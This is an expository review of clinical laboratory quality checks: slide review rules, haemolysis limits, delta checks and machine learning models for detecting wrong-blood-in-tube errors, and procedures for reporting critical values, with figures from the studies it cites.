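The hospital dropped the first three rules, which had led to 374 reviews and no changes. By the statistical rule of three, up to 0.8% of such reviews might still be useful, or about two a year at Vanderbilt's volume. The hospital kept the rules for high white cell counts and atypical lymphocytes, despite their low yield, because they had occasionally led to an important finding.

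The "other" category includes slides that technologists sent to a pathologist because they were unsure what they were looking at. Pathologists changed the reading in 77% of those cases, and half of them involved a change likely to matter. A fixed list of rules would have missed the technologists' uncertainty, because a trained person has to look at the slide first.

After the change, the number of pathologist reviews per blood count fell by 17%, and the share of reviews that changed a reading rose from 7% to 16%. Dropping useless reviews can explain only a little of that rise. If 7 reviews in 100 change a reading and the laboratory removes 17 that don't, the share becomes 7 in 83, or 8.4%. The rest must come from something else, such as a different mix of patients or chance variation in the few months of data collected after the change. The saving was modest, at roughly $50 a day.

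### Checking results that nobody reviewed

Review records show which holds were unnecessary, but not which wrong results passed every rule. Brown and colleagues say they could not measure these misses because they had data only on slides that reached a pathologist.

A laboratory can find some of a rule's misses when another rule sends the same sample for review. *Real-World Evaluation of the Sysmex XN-9100 WDF–WPC Workflow* (Romano, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) studied a flag for possible blasts or abnormal lymphocytes at a Florence hospital. A haematologist had examined slides from 4,531 samples and found 1,114 abnormal. The flag was absent from 131 of those, or 11.8%, and the haematologist saw them only because other rules had called for a review. The flag's real miss rate is probably higher, although Romano and colleagues present this result as its true burden of misses. The laboratory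 ran 75,882 blood counts in the same five months, and the study did not examine the other 71,351.

A more direct method is to review a random sample of released results, as the technologists in the thyroid trial did. Iowa could have kept reading one in ten of the samples it now releases between 2% and 5%, which would take about 114 hours a year for 684 slides. If those also revealed nothing new, the combined total of 1,254 would lower the upper limit from 0.5% to about 0.24%, without allowing for repeated patients. Choosing only one sample per patient would make each review more informative.

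Laboratories that examine cervical smears already do something similar. *Informatics applied to cytology* describes a standard quality check in which they reread some of the smears first called negative, either 10% of them or those from high-risk patients.

An audit can also start from patients who later turned out to be ill. In Poland's cervical screening programme, experts reread 374 slides that had been reported as negative before the women were diagnosed with cancer. According to *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, they judged 204 of them (54.6%) abnormal. But the organisers had mixed in other slides so that the experts wouldn't know which ones they were auditing, and the experts also called 198 of the 830 negative slides in that group (23.9%) abnormal. Some of the apparent misses may therefore reflect how readily experts see abnormalities on rereading. This kind of audit finds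 serious errors efficiently, but it can't give the miss rate for all released results because it starts only from patients who became ill.

### Letting the limit vary with the result

Raising a fixed limit, as Iowa did, reduces false alarms but risks more misses. The Mayo Clinic's laboratory found a way to release more results without tolerating larger errors, by using a second piece of information it already had.

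AST is an enzyme that doctors measure mainly to detect liver damage. Red blood cells also contain AST, so a sample in which they have burst (haemolysis) gives a falsely high result. A given amount of haemolysis adds about the same quantity of AST whatever the patient's true level, so the percentage error is larger when the true level is low. In *Can we use smarter hemolysis thresholds to reduce sample rejection rates?*, Tang and van Wijk write that one level of haemolysis raises an AST of 40 by more than 20% but an AST of 140 by less than 10%. A single haemolysis limit strict enough for the lower value would reject many high-AST samples in which the error is too small to matter.

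Mayo therefore raises the haemolysis limit as the measured AST rises (Katzman and Baumann, 2016, *Detecting and Handling Hemolysis Using Serum Indices*). Titus reports that the share of AST tests rejected fell from 8.1% to 1.5%, which spared patients 708 repeat blood draws in about a year. For direct bilirubin, similar changes reduced rejections from 7% to 2.7%.

Haemolysis lowers troponin T, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks, by about the same percentage at every level, so the size of the error gives no reason to relax the limit for high results. Mayo instead allows slightly more haemolysis when troponin is very low. It is strict near the values where doctors decide whether a patient may be having a heart attack, because a small false decrease there could change the diagnosis.

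These limits rest on experiments that measured how much haemolysis distorts each test. Tang and van Wijk caution that such experiments often use blood from healthy donors and that the contents of red cells vary from person to person. The published rejection rates don't show how many distorted results laboratories release under the new limits. To find out, a laboratory could compare some of the results it released from haemolysed samples with results from a fresh sample taken from the same patient at about the same time.

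## Delta checks: comparing a result with the patient's last one

An instrument can check for burst red cells and clots because they change the sample. But when a tube carries another patient's name, an error laboratories call "wrong blood in tube", the blood itself may be fine. The instrument then measures it correctly, and every value may look ordinary. The main clue in the laboratory's own data is that the results don't resemble the last ones from the person on the label. Laboratories introduced delta checks to look for this mismatch.

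### Blood from the wrong patient

*The Delta Check in Action* describes a case that led one hospital to write a policy on discrepant results. Several of a patient's chemistry and blood count results failed their delta checks. The laboratory telephoned the ward about a change in red cell size and released the blood count after a nurse acknowledged the call. Staff then confirmed and released the chemistry results. The laboratory also determined the patient's blood group before a transfusion, but it had no earlier group on file to compare. The patient received two units of blood and had a transfusion reaction, because someone had drawn blood from the wrong patient. The reaction was not fatal, which Straseski, who wrote the paper, attributes to an immune system weakened by HIV.

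The delta checks had worked, but nobody concluded from them that the blood came from the wrong patient. If staff confirmed the chemistry results by rerunning the same tube, they could only have learned that the instrument measured that blood consistently.

Mix-ups are hard to count because they leave no trace in the records. *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (Graham and Master, 2025) cites earlier work that puts the rate at about one in 3,500 samples. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate about 15 times as high, 4.32 per 1,000, with most of them undetected.

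### Setting the limit

A healthy person's results vary from day to day, and the instrument adds some variation of its own. The reference change value (RCV) is the smallest percentage change that these two sources are unlikely to produce. Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, calculate it as follows:

RCV = √2 × Z × √(CVa² + CVi²)

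- CVa is the analytical variation, or how much repeated measurements of the same material differ. Laboratories estimate it from their quality control samples.
- CVi is the within-person variation, or how much a stable person's level moves around its own average. Laboratories usually take it from published studies.
- Z sets how cautious the limit is. With Z = 1.96, a stable patient exceeds the limit 5% of the time, and with Z = 2.58, 1% of the time.
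- √2 appears because the check compares two results, each with its own variation. Their variances add up, so the difference has √2 times the standard deviation of a single result.

Both CVs are standard deviations expressed as a percentage of the mean.

For creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to judge how well the kidneys work, Hong and colleagues measured a CVa of 4.59%, and Rimac and colleagues list a CVi of 4.4%. The square root of 4.59² + 4.4² is 6.36, and multiplying by 1.96 and √2 gives an RCV of 17.6%. If a patient's last creatinine was 80 µmol/L, the next could be anywhere from 66 to 94 µmol/L without an alert.

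Mean corpuscular volume (MCV), the average size of a person's red cells, has a CVi of 0.8%. If the CVa is 1%, the RCV is 3.5%. A change from 90 to 94 femtolitres would therefore raise an alert.

The answer depends on the figures used. For creatinine, Hong and colleagues used a CVi of 5.95% and got 20.8%. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a CVa of 2.5% and a CVi of 4.7%, which give 14.8%.

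A bigger problem is that hospital patients are not stable. Hong and colleagues applied the formula to 491,699 pairs of inpatient results. If illness and treatment had changed nothing, the 95% limits would have flagged about 5% of pairs. Instead, they flagged 15.9% for creatinine and 45.7% for glucose. The hospital's existing creatinine limits, a rise of 50% or a fall of 36%, flagged 2.1% of creatinine pairs.

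Some laboratories therefore set limits from the changes they see in their own patients. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021) describes limits set at the 5th and 95th percentiles of those changes at a Barcelona hospital. For creatinine, the limits allowed a fall of up to 25% or a rise of up to 40%, a range about twice as wide as the formula gives. For MCV, they allowed a change of 4% either way, close to the formula's 3.5%, presumably because most illnesses change red cell size slowly.

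Laboratories also limit how far back the comparison goes, because a longer gap gives a patient more time to change. Rimac and colleagues suggest two to five days for routine chemistry in hospitals. A patient with no recent result gets no delta check. Even in a full year of data from Barcelona, 37% of creatinine results had no earlier result from the same patient.

### Which tests can tell two patients apart

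A limit that stable patients rarely exceed helps catch mix-ups only if the difference between two patients' results often exceeds it. The index of individuality measures this by dividing the within-person variation, CVi, by the variation between people, CVg. When the index is low, each person's results vary little compared with the differences between people. Rimac and colleagues recommend delta checks for frequently ordered tests with a low index, generally below 0.6.

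The table's CVi, CVg and index values come from Rimac and colleagues. The last column estimates how often a randomly chosen stranger's result would differ from the patient's last one by more than the RCV. The estimates assume bell-shaped distributions, with a CVa of 1% for MCV and Hong and colleagues' CVa values for the other two tests.

| Test | CVi | CVg | Index | RCV (95%) | Swaps that exceed the RCV |
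|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCV | 0.8% | 3.9% | 0.21 | 3.5% | 54% |
| Creatinine | 4.4% | 16.2% | 0.27 | 17.6% | 47% |
| Potassium | 3.9% | 5.3% | 0.74 | 11.5% | 23% |

Potassium is a poor choice for detecting swapped samples because the body keeps it within nearly the same narrow range in everyone, so a stranger's potassium usually looks like one the patient could have had. Straseski cites a computer simulation of mislabelled samples at two hospitals with very different patients, which also found that sodium and potassium were unlikely to reveal a mix-up. MCV was the best predictor and raised the fewest false alarms, but even MCV would miss nearly half of the swaps in this calculation.

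### What delta check alerts turned out to be

The largest study of delta checks in practice is *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017), a survey in the College of American Pathologists' Q-Probes quality programme. Staff at 49 institutions recorded what they did about each alert and what they found. The survey covered 4,505 testing episodes, which produced 6,541 alerts because one sample can fail several delta checks.

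| Testing problem | Episodes | Share of 4,505 |
|---|---|---|
| Interference (such as haemolysis) | 77 | 1.7% |
| Contamination | 62 | 1.4% |
| Clotting | 51 | 1.1% |
| Other | 27 | 0.6% |
| Mislabelled sample | 12 | 0.3% |
| Measurement error | 5 | 0.1% |
| Total | 234 | 5.2% |

Only one episode in about 375 led staff to a mislabelled sample. In 55.8% of episodes the laboratory reported the results with no change or comment. Most alerts reflected a real change in the patient, from illness, treatment or a transfusion. If each episode had one cause, these changes explain about 62% of episodes by the paper's percentages and 81% by its counts, which don't agree for treatment and transfusion.

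Potassium and sodium tests are poorly suited to finding mix-ups, but their alerts had high yields. Ford (2015), who interviewed two of the researchers, reports that investigations found a testing problem in 14% of potassium alerts and 11.9% of sodium alerts, but only 2.5% of creatinine alerts. This fits the kinds of problem in the table, since haemolysis and stray intravenous fluid can change potassium or sodium a great deal, and such accidents were far more common than mix-ups.

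Twelve mislabelled samples may be an undercount. An alert means that two results differ, and either could be wrong. According to Ford, 23.8% of the testing problems involved the earlier sample, yet staff checked the current sample 36 times as often as the earlier one. When they collected a new sample, the discrepancy remained in 69.4% of cases. That usually suggests a real change in the patient, but the new result would also differ from the old one if the old sample had come from someone else. The survey also followed only samples that raised an alert, so it can't show how many mix-ups the delta checks missed.

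The median laboratory raised three alerts per 1,000 tests, with 0.3 at the 10th percentile and eight at the 90th. In a tenth of the laboratories, staff left roughly 80% or more of the alerts uninvestigated. Schifman told Ford that a laboratory should always do something about an alert. For a laboratory that ignores four in five, a more realistic goal may be to raise fewer and better alerts.

### Why most mix-up alerts are false

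Suppose one sample in 3,500 is a mix-up, and a delta check catches 90% of mix-ups and passes 98% of correct samples. Such a check would perform much better than any single test in the table of swaps. In 350,000 samples there are 100 mix-ups, and the check catches 90 of them. It also holds 2% of the 349,900 correct samples, or 6,998. Of the 7,088 alerts, 90 are true, a positive predictive value of about 1.3%.

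Catching every mix-up would raise that figure only to 1.4%. Reducing false alarms would help far more. With a specificity of 99.9%, the check would raise about 350 false alarms instead of 6,998, and one alert in five would be true. Clinical colleagues told Graham and Master that about 20% of alerts would have to be right for them to act on one.

The result also depends on the assumed error rate. At 4.32 mix-ups per 1,000 samples, the original check would have a positive predictive value of 16%. A laboratory that doesn't know its mix-up rate therefore can't predict what share of its alerts will be real mix-ups, even if it knows the check's sensitivity and specificity.

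### Models that combine several tests

Looking at several tests together can reduce false alarms. A modest change in red cell size, haemoglobin or platelets means little alone, but a shift in all three is more suspicious. Researchers now train models to recognise such patterns. Known mix-ups are too rare to learn from, so researchers usually simulate them by taking two consecutive sets of results from one patient and replacing the later set with another patient's. Farrell (2023), in *A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood*, points out that staff do well to find a handful of mix-ups a year, while a model can train on tens of thousands of simulated ones.

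Sürmeli and colleagues measured how much each additional test helps, using German hospital data in which about half the pairs were simulated mix-ups. A model that used only MCV was right 83% of the time. Adding red cell distribution width, which measures how much a person's red cells vary in size, raised this to 89%, and adding haemoglobin raised it to 90%. Most measures of performance stopped improving beyond six tests. The researchers excluded samples taken within 90 days of a transfusion, which mixes another person's red cells into the patient's blood, so the results may not hold for those patients.

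Testing a model on data in which half the samples are wrong makes it look far more useful than it would be in a laboratory, where errors are much rarer. Farrell calculated that if the best model from earlier simulations, with sensitivity and specificity of 99%, were used at a realistic error rate, only 3% of the samples it flagged would be wrong (its positive predictive value).

Farrell and colleagues then tested a blood count model on real samples. They had trained it on 135,128 current and previous results with simulated errors. For 22 weeks, they ran it on 38,187 blood counts that had already passed the routine checks of a public hospital laboratory. Each week, they compared the blood group and other inherited red cell markers of the five samples that the model rated most suspicious with those of the patient's previous sample. Of the 110 samples checked, 12 were mix-ups, a positive predictive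 value of 10.9%.

These were real errors that routine procedures had missed. They occurred in about one in 3,200 blood counts, already slightly more than the rate commonly assumed for all mix-ups. Because the researchers investigated only 110 samples, the hospital's true rate was probably higher. The weekly review came too late to stop the results, so Farrell also proposed thresholds for immediate use. The stricter one would flag four samples in 10,000 and find three-quarters of the mix-ups found at the looser one. Its positive predictive value would be 60%, or roughly nine mix-ups among 15 flagged samples in this study. A few more false alarms would lower that figure considerably, and Farrell wants more data before relying on it.

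Graham and Master developed a similar model at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They simulated mix-ups by swapping results between patients in the same department at about the same time, since real swaps are likely to happen that way. They trained the model on data in which half the samples were wrong, then tested it on data with a realistic share of errors. *A machine learning approach to protect patients from blood tube mix-ups* (Graham, 2024) describes a test set of about 11,000 samples with three simulated errors. At a threshold of 0.95, the model caught all three but raised 61 false alarms. A higher threshold reduced the false alarms to roughly 11, for a positive predictive value of about 21%, and the model still caught all three errors. Above that threshold, it missed one.

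The low share of errors makes this a fairer test of false alarms, but three errors are too few to estimate sensitivity well. A model that catches only 37% of mix-ups would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The team also used the same three errors to choose the threshold. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that the model's estimated positive predictive value ranged from 0.01 to 0.75, depending on the threshold and the type of blood count.

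Indirect evidence suggests that the model detects real mix-ups. Some years earlier, the hospital had begun scanning barcodes on the patient and the tube when staff drew blood. Master says that when the team ran the model on historical data, the rate of predicted mix-ups was clearly lower after the change, though not zero. If the model were only reacting to sick children whose blood counts change quickly, scanning barcodes should have made no difference. Other changes at the hospital in those years could also have lowered the rate.

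Tortosa-Carreres, Vañó-Bellver and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model for accurate detection*, included real mix-ups as well as simulated ones. Their model combines chemistry and blood count results. They trained it on 324 cases and tested it on 108 more from the same source, and half of the cases were wrong. They also tested it on two external groups of 800 and 460 cases, of which 5% were wrong. Every group had equal numbers of real and simulated errors. Sensitivity was at least 90% and specificity was 98% to 99%. In the original group, the model did better than delta checks on single tests.

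The external groups contained only about 30 real mix-ups in total. Their error rate of 5% is 175 times the usual estimate of one in 3,500. A model with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 70% in those groups, but only 1.3% in daily use, as calculated above.

### How well laboratory staff catch mix-ups

When a sample fails a delta check, a person usually decides whether to believe the result. *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021) tested how well laboratory staff do this. Volunteer staff reviewed 500 sets of sodium, potassium, urea, creatinine and similar results, some of them simulated mix-ups, alongside the patient's results from the previous seven days. They were right 77.8% of the time. On the larger test set from which those 500 came, the best of eight models scored 92.1% and a simple decision tree scored 86.5%. PSNet's *Machine learning models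 outperform manual result review* reports that models also had higher accuracy, sensitivity and specificity than staff on blood counts.

A natural compromise is to show staff the model's prediction and let them make the final decision. *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021) tried this on 510 sets of results, half of them simulated mix-ups:

| | Model alone | Staff with the model's prediction |
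|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 81.2% |
| Sensitivity | 90.6% | 73.7% |
| Specificity | 94.5% | 88.6% |

The model misclassified 38 sets. Staff corrected 8 of these, but they also overruled the model in about 66 cases where it had been right. In *Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2022), staff who saw the reasons for each prediction were no more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, and they agreed with the model 83.3% of the time, compared with 81.8%.

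These experiments test only whether people can recognise a mix-up from numbers on a screen. Laboratory staff can also inspect the label, ask who drew the blood, compare blood groups or request a new sample. Mix-ups are also far rarer at work than in the experiments, so the volunteers had little experience of them. Farrell concludes that the model alone should decide which samples to flag, and that staff should then investigate them. That division of work fits the evidence, since an investigation can produce information that isn't in the numbers.

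Staff do better than some kinds of model. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a study in which trained professionals recognised simulated contamination with intravenous fluid better than GPT-4 did, though newer general-purpose language models have long since overtaken GPT-4.

### Are delta checks still worthwhile?

Barcodes have weakened the original case for delta checks. Kampfrath (2017) writes in *Delta Checks Checkup* that wristbands and scanning have drastically reduced mislabelling, and that many institutions are revising or questioning their delta limits. As barcodes prevent more mix-ups, a smaller share of delta-check alerts are true.

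Kampfrath replies that delta checks now mostly catch other problems, such as too little blood in the tube, the wrong type of tube or contamination with intravenous fluid. The fluid can enter a sample when a nurse draws blood from the line that delivers it, and even an invisible amount can greatly change the electrolyte results. It can also dilute the sample and lower the blood count, so that the patient appears to have lost blood. In *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026) developed models to find such samples and the unnecessary transfusions that followed.

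Data on real errors in Barcelona support this reply. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro applied their limits to 43 reports that staff had found to be wrong, 31 because of contamination from an intravenous line and 12 because of mislabelling. Not every report included every test.

| Test | Contaminated reports caught | Mislabelled reports caught |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 21 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
| Glucose | 21 of 31 | 3 of 12 |
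| Creatinine | 15 of 31 | 10 of 12 |
| MCV | 6 of 30 | 4 of 12 |

Potassium and glucose were best at detecting contamination and creatinine at detecting mislabelling, although 12 mislabelled reports are too few to rank the tests reliably. Together, the limits for all the tests caught all 43 errors. But staff had found these errors by reviewing the results, so the collection leaves out any too subtle for them to notice. The limits are also narrow enough to hold about 10% of results on each test. If five tests were independent, 41% of correct reports would fail at least one.

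Other rules catch some of what delta checks find. Of the 234 problems in the Q-Probes survey, 77 were interference, which a haemolysis index can detect without a previous result, and 51 were clotting, for which many instruments have their own warning. Contamination and mislabelling made up 74 problems, or 1.6% of episodes. A laboratory with good sample checks may therefore gain less from delta checks than the overall 5.2% suggests. Yilmaz and colleagues also propose pooling failed delta checks across many patients to detect instrument drift.

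Graham and Master defend checking for mix-ups even where staff scan barcodes, because scanning doesn't eliminate mix-ups and a single one can do serious harm. They add that many health systems can't yet afford full barcode scanning and that a model could protect their patients in the meantime.

Hong and colleagues suggest that delta checks are now more useful for noticing important changes in a patient's condition. If so, holding the result is a poor response because it delays information the doctor needs. Iowa's procedure for critical values, in which the software releases the result and staff telephone the ward, would suit this purpose better.

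## Critical values: making sure an urgent result reaches someone

A critical value is usually right, so the laboratory's main task is to get it to someone who can act on it.

Lundberg came to describe a laboratory test as nine steps. A doctor orders the test. Staff collect, identify, transport, process and analyse the specimen, then report the result. The doctor interprets the result and acts on it. The test fails if any step fails. By that definition, the 1969 glucose test in Los Angeles failed, although the result was correct.

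American regulations require a laboratory to alert the responsible person immediately when a result indicates an imminent danger to life. Astion (2004) points out in *The Result Stopped Here* that the regulations don't say which tests or values count, or who may take the call.

### Which results go on the list

Lundberg's first list had 11 measurements, including sodium, potassium, glucose, haemoglobin and blood oxygen, plus bacteria in a blood culture or in spinal fluid. The hospital called these results "panic values" until critics objected that good doctors should never panic.

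Each hospital sets its own limits. Niu, Yan and colleagues (2013), in *Utility and Necessity of Repeat Testing of Critical Values*, give these for a Chinese military hospital:

| Test | Critical if below | Critical if above | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium, mmol/L | 2.5 | 6.5 | Abnormal heart rhythm |
| Sodium, mmol/L | 120 | 160 | Seizures and coma |
| Glucose, mmol/L | 2.8 | 30 | Brain damage if low, severe dehydration if high |

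The young man in Los Angeles had a glucose of 0.3 in these units. Among 72,259 specimens, the Chinese hospital found 601 results beyond its limits for these three tests and calcium, so at most one specimen in 120 had a critical value.

Lundberg later proposed a second list of "vital values", such as a positive tuberculosis culture or a cervical smear that shows cancer. These results need action just as much as critical values do, but not within minutes.

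### From the result to the telephone call

Suppose an instrument reports a potassium of 6.9 for a ward patient at two in the morning. The technologist first has to decide whether the result is believable, because the sample may be haemolysed or contaminated, and treatment to lower a normal potassium could do harm. *Gestión del proceso posanalítico en los laboratorios clínicos*, a Spanish guidance paper, recommends that staff check the calibration, the quality control results and any dilution. They should also check whether the patient has a known diagnosis and whether the laboratory has already reported a critical value for that patient.

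Most laboratories also repeat the measurement before they call, according to *Critical lab results: do they need to be repeated before reporting?* In the Croatian recommendations *Post-analytical laboratory work*, Lenicek Krleza, Honovic and colleagues (2019) advise against waiting for the repeat, because it delays the call and makes the result only slightly more reliable. They recommend that laboratories report a critical value within 30 minutes of confirming it. The reruns that Kim and colleagues studied rarely found an error, which supports calling without waiting for the repeat.

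The technologist then telephones someone responsible for the patient. Lundberg's procedure did not allow the technologist to leave a message, and whoever took the call had to agree to find a doctor who could act quickly. *Clinical Laboratory Critical Value Notification*, a hospital laboratory's written policy, sets a target of calling within five minutes of verifying the result. If a nurse takes the call, the technologist must confirm that the nurse understands how serious the result is and that the doctor should be told within 15 minutes.

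Under the policy, the recipient then reads back "what was written down", which lets the caller catch a writing mistake as well as a misheard number.

The technologist records the call. Lenicek Krleza and colleagues say the record should include at least the patient's name, ward and laboratory number, the result, the time, the method, and the names of the caller and the recipient. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics of the Croatian Society* (Podolar, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2026) adds that staff should note when they could not reach the responsible doctor.

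A laboratory needs a plan for when it cannot reach the caregiver. *Analysis of Laboratory Repeat Critical Values at a Large Tertiary Teaching Hospital* describes the one a Chinese hospital used in 2010. For outpatients, who may be at home when the result comes out, the technician called the patient or a relative, then the doctor who had ordered the test, and finally the hospital's emergency centre. *Critical values notification*, a 2015 survey of 69 Nigerian laboratories that report critical values, found that only 18 had a way to deal with an unreachable caregiver. Of the 38 that used the telephone, only nine asked the person who took the call to read the result back.

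Even a completed call doesn't guarantee that the doctor knows. Astion describes a 91-year-old woman whose test for *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, came back positive on a Friday night. The laboratory called the infection control team, which told a nurse covering the ward temporarily. That nurse assumed the doctor would look up the result. Later nurses assumed the doctor already knew, because the woman was receiving vancomycin, an antibiotic that treats this infection when swallowed. She was getting it through a vein, for a different infection. Her bowel infection went untreated for three days. The test was not on the laboratory's critical list, so no procedure required anyone to speak to a doctor.

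### How long calls take and how often they fail

Valenstein, Wagar and colleagues (2008), in *Notification of critical results*, reviewed 3,545 critical results at 121 laboratories for the College of American Pathologists. At the median laboratory, staff notified someone five minutes after the test was complete and 56.5 minutes after specimen collection. Halving that five minutes would save two or three minutes, less than faster transport might save. Valenstein and colleagues consider missed calls more dangerous than slow ones.

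Some critical results are never reported. MLO's *Cocreating critical limits for enhanced acute care* cites a 2015 study of 2,604 critical results from INR tests, which measure how slowly blood clots. Laboratories reported 93.4% within their own time limits and never reported 1.0%, or about 26 results. A laboratory's average notification time would miss such failures because it includes only calls that got through. Podolar and colleagues offer an alternative measure that would capture them, the share of results successfully reported.

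Who takes the call also matters. In an earlier survey of 623 American laboratories that Astion cites, staff gave inpatient results to nurses 40% of the time, to ward clerks more than 30% of the time and to the ordering or on-call doctor only 12% of the time. By the 2008 survey, 89% of results went first to a licensed caregiver, which includes nurses, and 96% of calls included a read-back, according to CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* (2008). However, *Critical values comparison* (Wagar, Friedberg and colleagues, 2007) found that 27% of 163 laboratories let non-practitioners accept inpatient results, and only 56% had a written policy or procedure.

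In an interview for *Good news on critical values, says Q-Probes audit* (Paxton, 2008), Valenstein said that calling a clerk saves very little time and makes a read-back less likely. The choice between a doctor and a nurse is harder. The doctor learns of a positive blood culture sooner from a direct call, but often has to ask a nurse which drugs the patient is taking before prescribing an antibiotic. A nurse who takes the call can collect that information first. In teaching hospitals, the doctor who ordered the test may also have gone off duty, so the laboratory has to call again.

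Software could find the right person and keep trying to reach them, but only one of the 121 institutions had an automated system that verified contact. Astion cites two early systems. One automatically paged the covering doctor and reduced treatment delays. The other increased the share of inpatients who received appropriate care and shortened hospital stays. In 2026, Podolar and colleagues still describe the telephone as the usual method, though they accept email and other messages. An automated message needs an acknowledgement from the recipient and a fallback to a telephone call, because a message can reach a device without anyone reading it.

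### Holding the result or releasing it

Rimac and colleagues recommend that software hold every critical value until a person validates it, and that the laboratory then report it immediately. Starks and colleagues describe how Iowa's blood count laboratory releases a critical value without this hold if it has no other flag, and staff also telephone the ward.

Holding a result gives a technologist the chance to stop a false one before a doctor acts on it, but it also causes delay. Until someone opens the queue, a doctor who checks the record won't see an urgent and probably correct result that the laboratory already has. The laboratory's statistics may not include this delay. Podolar and colleagues measure the 30 minutes from when the laboratory releases the report, so a result could wait 40 minutes for validation and still count as reported in five minutes.

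Releasing the result removes that wait and gives the ward two ways to learn of it. Frank Schneider, who worked on the 2008 survey, told Paxton that a person on the ward might see the value while the laboratory was still trying to get through. But a doctor could also act on a wrong value before anyone in the laboratory has looked at it. Iowa reduces this danger by holding critical values that have another flag, such as one for clumped platelets, though an error that no other rule detects will still go out. The laboratory also needs a separate way to track outstanding calls, because a released result is no longer in the review queue, where staff would see it.

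Iowa's design seems better where other rules reliably detect spoiled samples, because a reviewer can then add little and the delay may harm the patient. A laboratory that doesn't measure haemolysis has more reason to hold a high potassium result for review.

CAP Today reports that 50.4% of laboratories in the 2008 survey telephoned caregivers before releasing a critical result, and that these laboratories notified caregivers an average of 11 minutes sooner after specimen collection. Calling first probably explains only part of this difference, because the median laboratory made the call about five minutes after completing the test. Smaller and rural hospitals were also faster, and they may be more likely to call first.

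### How long the list should be

A longer list, or limits closer to normal, will catch more emergencies but produce more calls. At the median laboratory in the 2008 survey, 2% of results met the criteria for a critical value. At Çinpolat's laboratory, which handles about 9,000 tests a day, that rate would mean 180 calls a day, or one every eight minutes.

Doctors often want to be told about more results than the critical limits require. *Clinician's opinion about critical risk results* reports what doctors at a Croatian hospital thought of the national limits. The limit for platelets is 20 billion per litre, but individual doctors proposed figures from 30 to 100. Three anaesthetists asked for 80, citing guidelines for invasive procedures. Others wanted to be told about high glucose at 20 or 25 mmol/L instead of 27.8. Only a few doctors made each request, but the requests show why one list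 rarely suits every ward. A platelet count of 70 may matter a great deal just before an operation and be routine for a patient on chemotherapy.

The argument for a shorter list is that frequent calls cause fatigue. Schneider told Paxton that some patients have a critical value at every blood draw, so the ward gets a call every four or eight hours about a result that won't change the treatment. After 20 such calls, nobody may respond to the next one. Software developers may similarly stop reading an AI agent's requests for approval. Wagar gave the example of diabetic patients whose glucose has been high for some time. Even so, a separate survey that Paxton cites found that 87% of doctors were satisfied with how their laboratory handled these calls.

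Evidence on whether calls change treatment is mixed. *Critical insights* cites a study in which nearly two-thirds of urgent reports led to a change in clinical decisions or treatment. *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* found that 82 of 120 patients with critical results (68.3%) at Tygerberg hospital in South Africa received no new treatment after the laboratory's call.

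Those 82 calls were not necessarily false alarms, since a third of the 120 patients died and many of the results probably did indicate danger. In 65 cases, doctors had based their decisions on bedside tests, which suggests they often knew about the problem before the laboratory called. Stricter limits would reduce the number of such calls, but would also eliminate calls about patients whose doctors didn't know.

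To reduce calls, some laboratories have a written policy that staff need not call again about the same test within a set time. A simple version of this rule would not require a new call for a patient whose potassium was 6.6 yesterday and is 7.4 today. A safer version would require one if the value had moved further from normal. Vancouver's slide review rule similarly uses the patient's previous result.

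Northwell Health, a group of 23 hospitals in New York State, kept its critical list and added a much shorter one. Newitt (2019) reports that a patient died in one of its emergency departments in 2010 after a call about a very low haemoglobin did not reach the right person. Managers estimated that the existing system worked 99.9% of the time and feared that a major change would make it worse. They chose four "hypercritical" limits:

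- glucose of 30 mg/dL (1.7 mmol/L) or less
- potassium of 2.0 or less
- potassium of 7.0 or more
- haemoglobin of 5.0 g/dL or less

For these results, the caller starts with a script: "Do not hang up the phone. I'm calling with a hypercritical lab value." After the read-back, the caller asks whether a doctor or the hospital's rapid response team is already evaluating the patient. If not, the laboratory sends the team itself.

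Doctors on the response teams worried about false alarms, so the laboratory counted how often each limit would have triggered a call in its past results, and the numbers were low enough to reassure them. Hospital leaders later reviewed every case in which the laboratory had sent the team, and thought that in about half of them this had probably prevented a very bad outcome. That is encouraging, but these leaders had helped to create the policy, and they had no comparison group.

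### Setting limits from outcomes

Hospitals often choose their limits by consulting staff or copying other hospitals. For example, *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management* explains that Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok revises its list every one to two years through discussion between pathologists and clinicians. Limits are fairly similar across hospitals. Wagar and colleagues describe the variation among the middle 80% of laboratories as slight. For potassium, Valenstein reported a median upper limit of 6.2, with a tenth of laboratories at 6.0 or lower and a tenth at 6.5 or higher. But hospitals may agree only because they copied one another.

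Valenstein suggested using death rates instead. At one large hospital, 4% of patients with a potassium of 6.2 died within 24 hours, compared with 1% of those with a potassium of 5. Valenstein asked whether this made 6.2 a critical value. We can't tell from these figures alone, because they don't show how many of the deaths a faster call would have prevented.

In *Outcome-Based Critical Result Thresholds in the Adult Patient Population*, Tan, Yang and colleagues used an intensive care database to set limits at the values where the predicted probability of death reached 90%. Potassium was critical below 2.2 or above 6.6, close to the limits in use. Sodium was critical below 123 or above 153, narrower limits than the Chinese hospital's.

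A potassium of 6.6 has a 90% predicted risk of death in one analysis, while 6.2 has a 4% risk in the other. The 0.4 difference in potassium can't plausibly explain that gap. Intensive care patients are much sicker, and Tan and colleagues looked at whether patients died or went home, not at deaths within a day. A 90% risk is also hard to defend as the threshold for calling a doctor, since a patient with a 30% risk may gain more from treatment.

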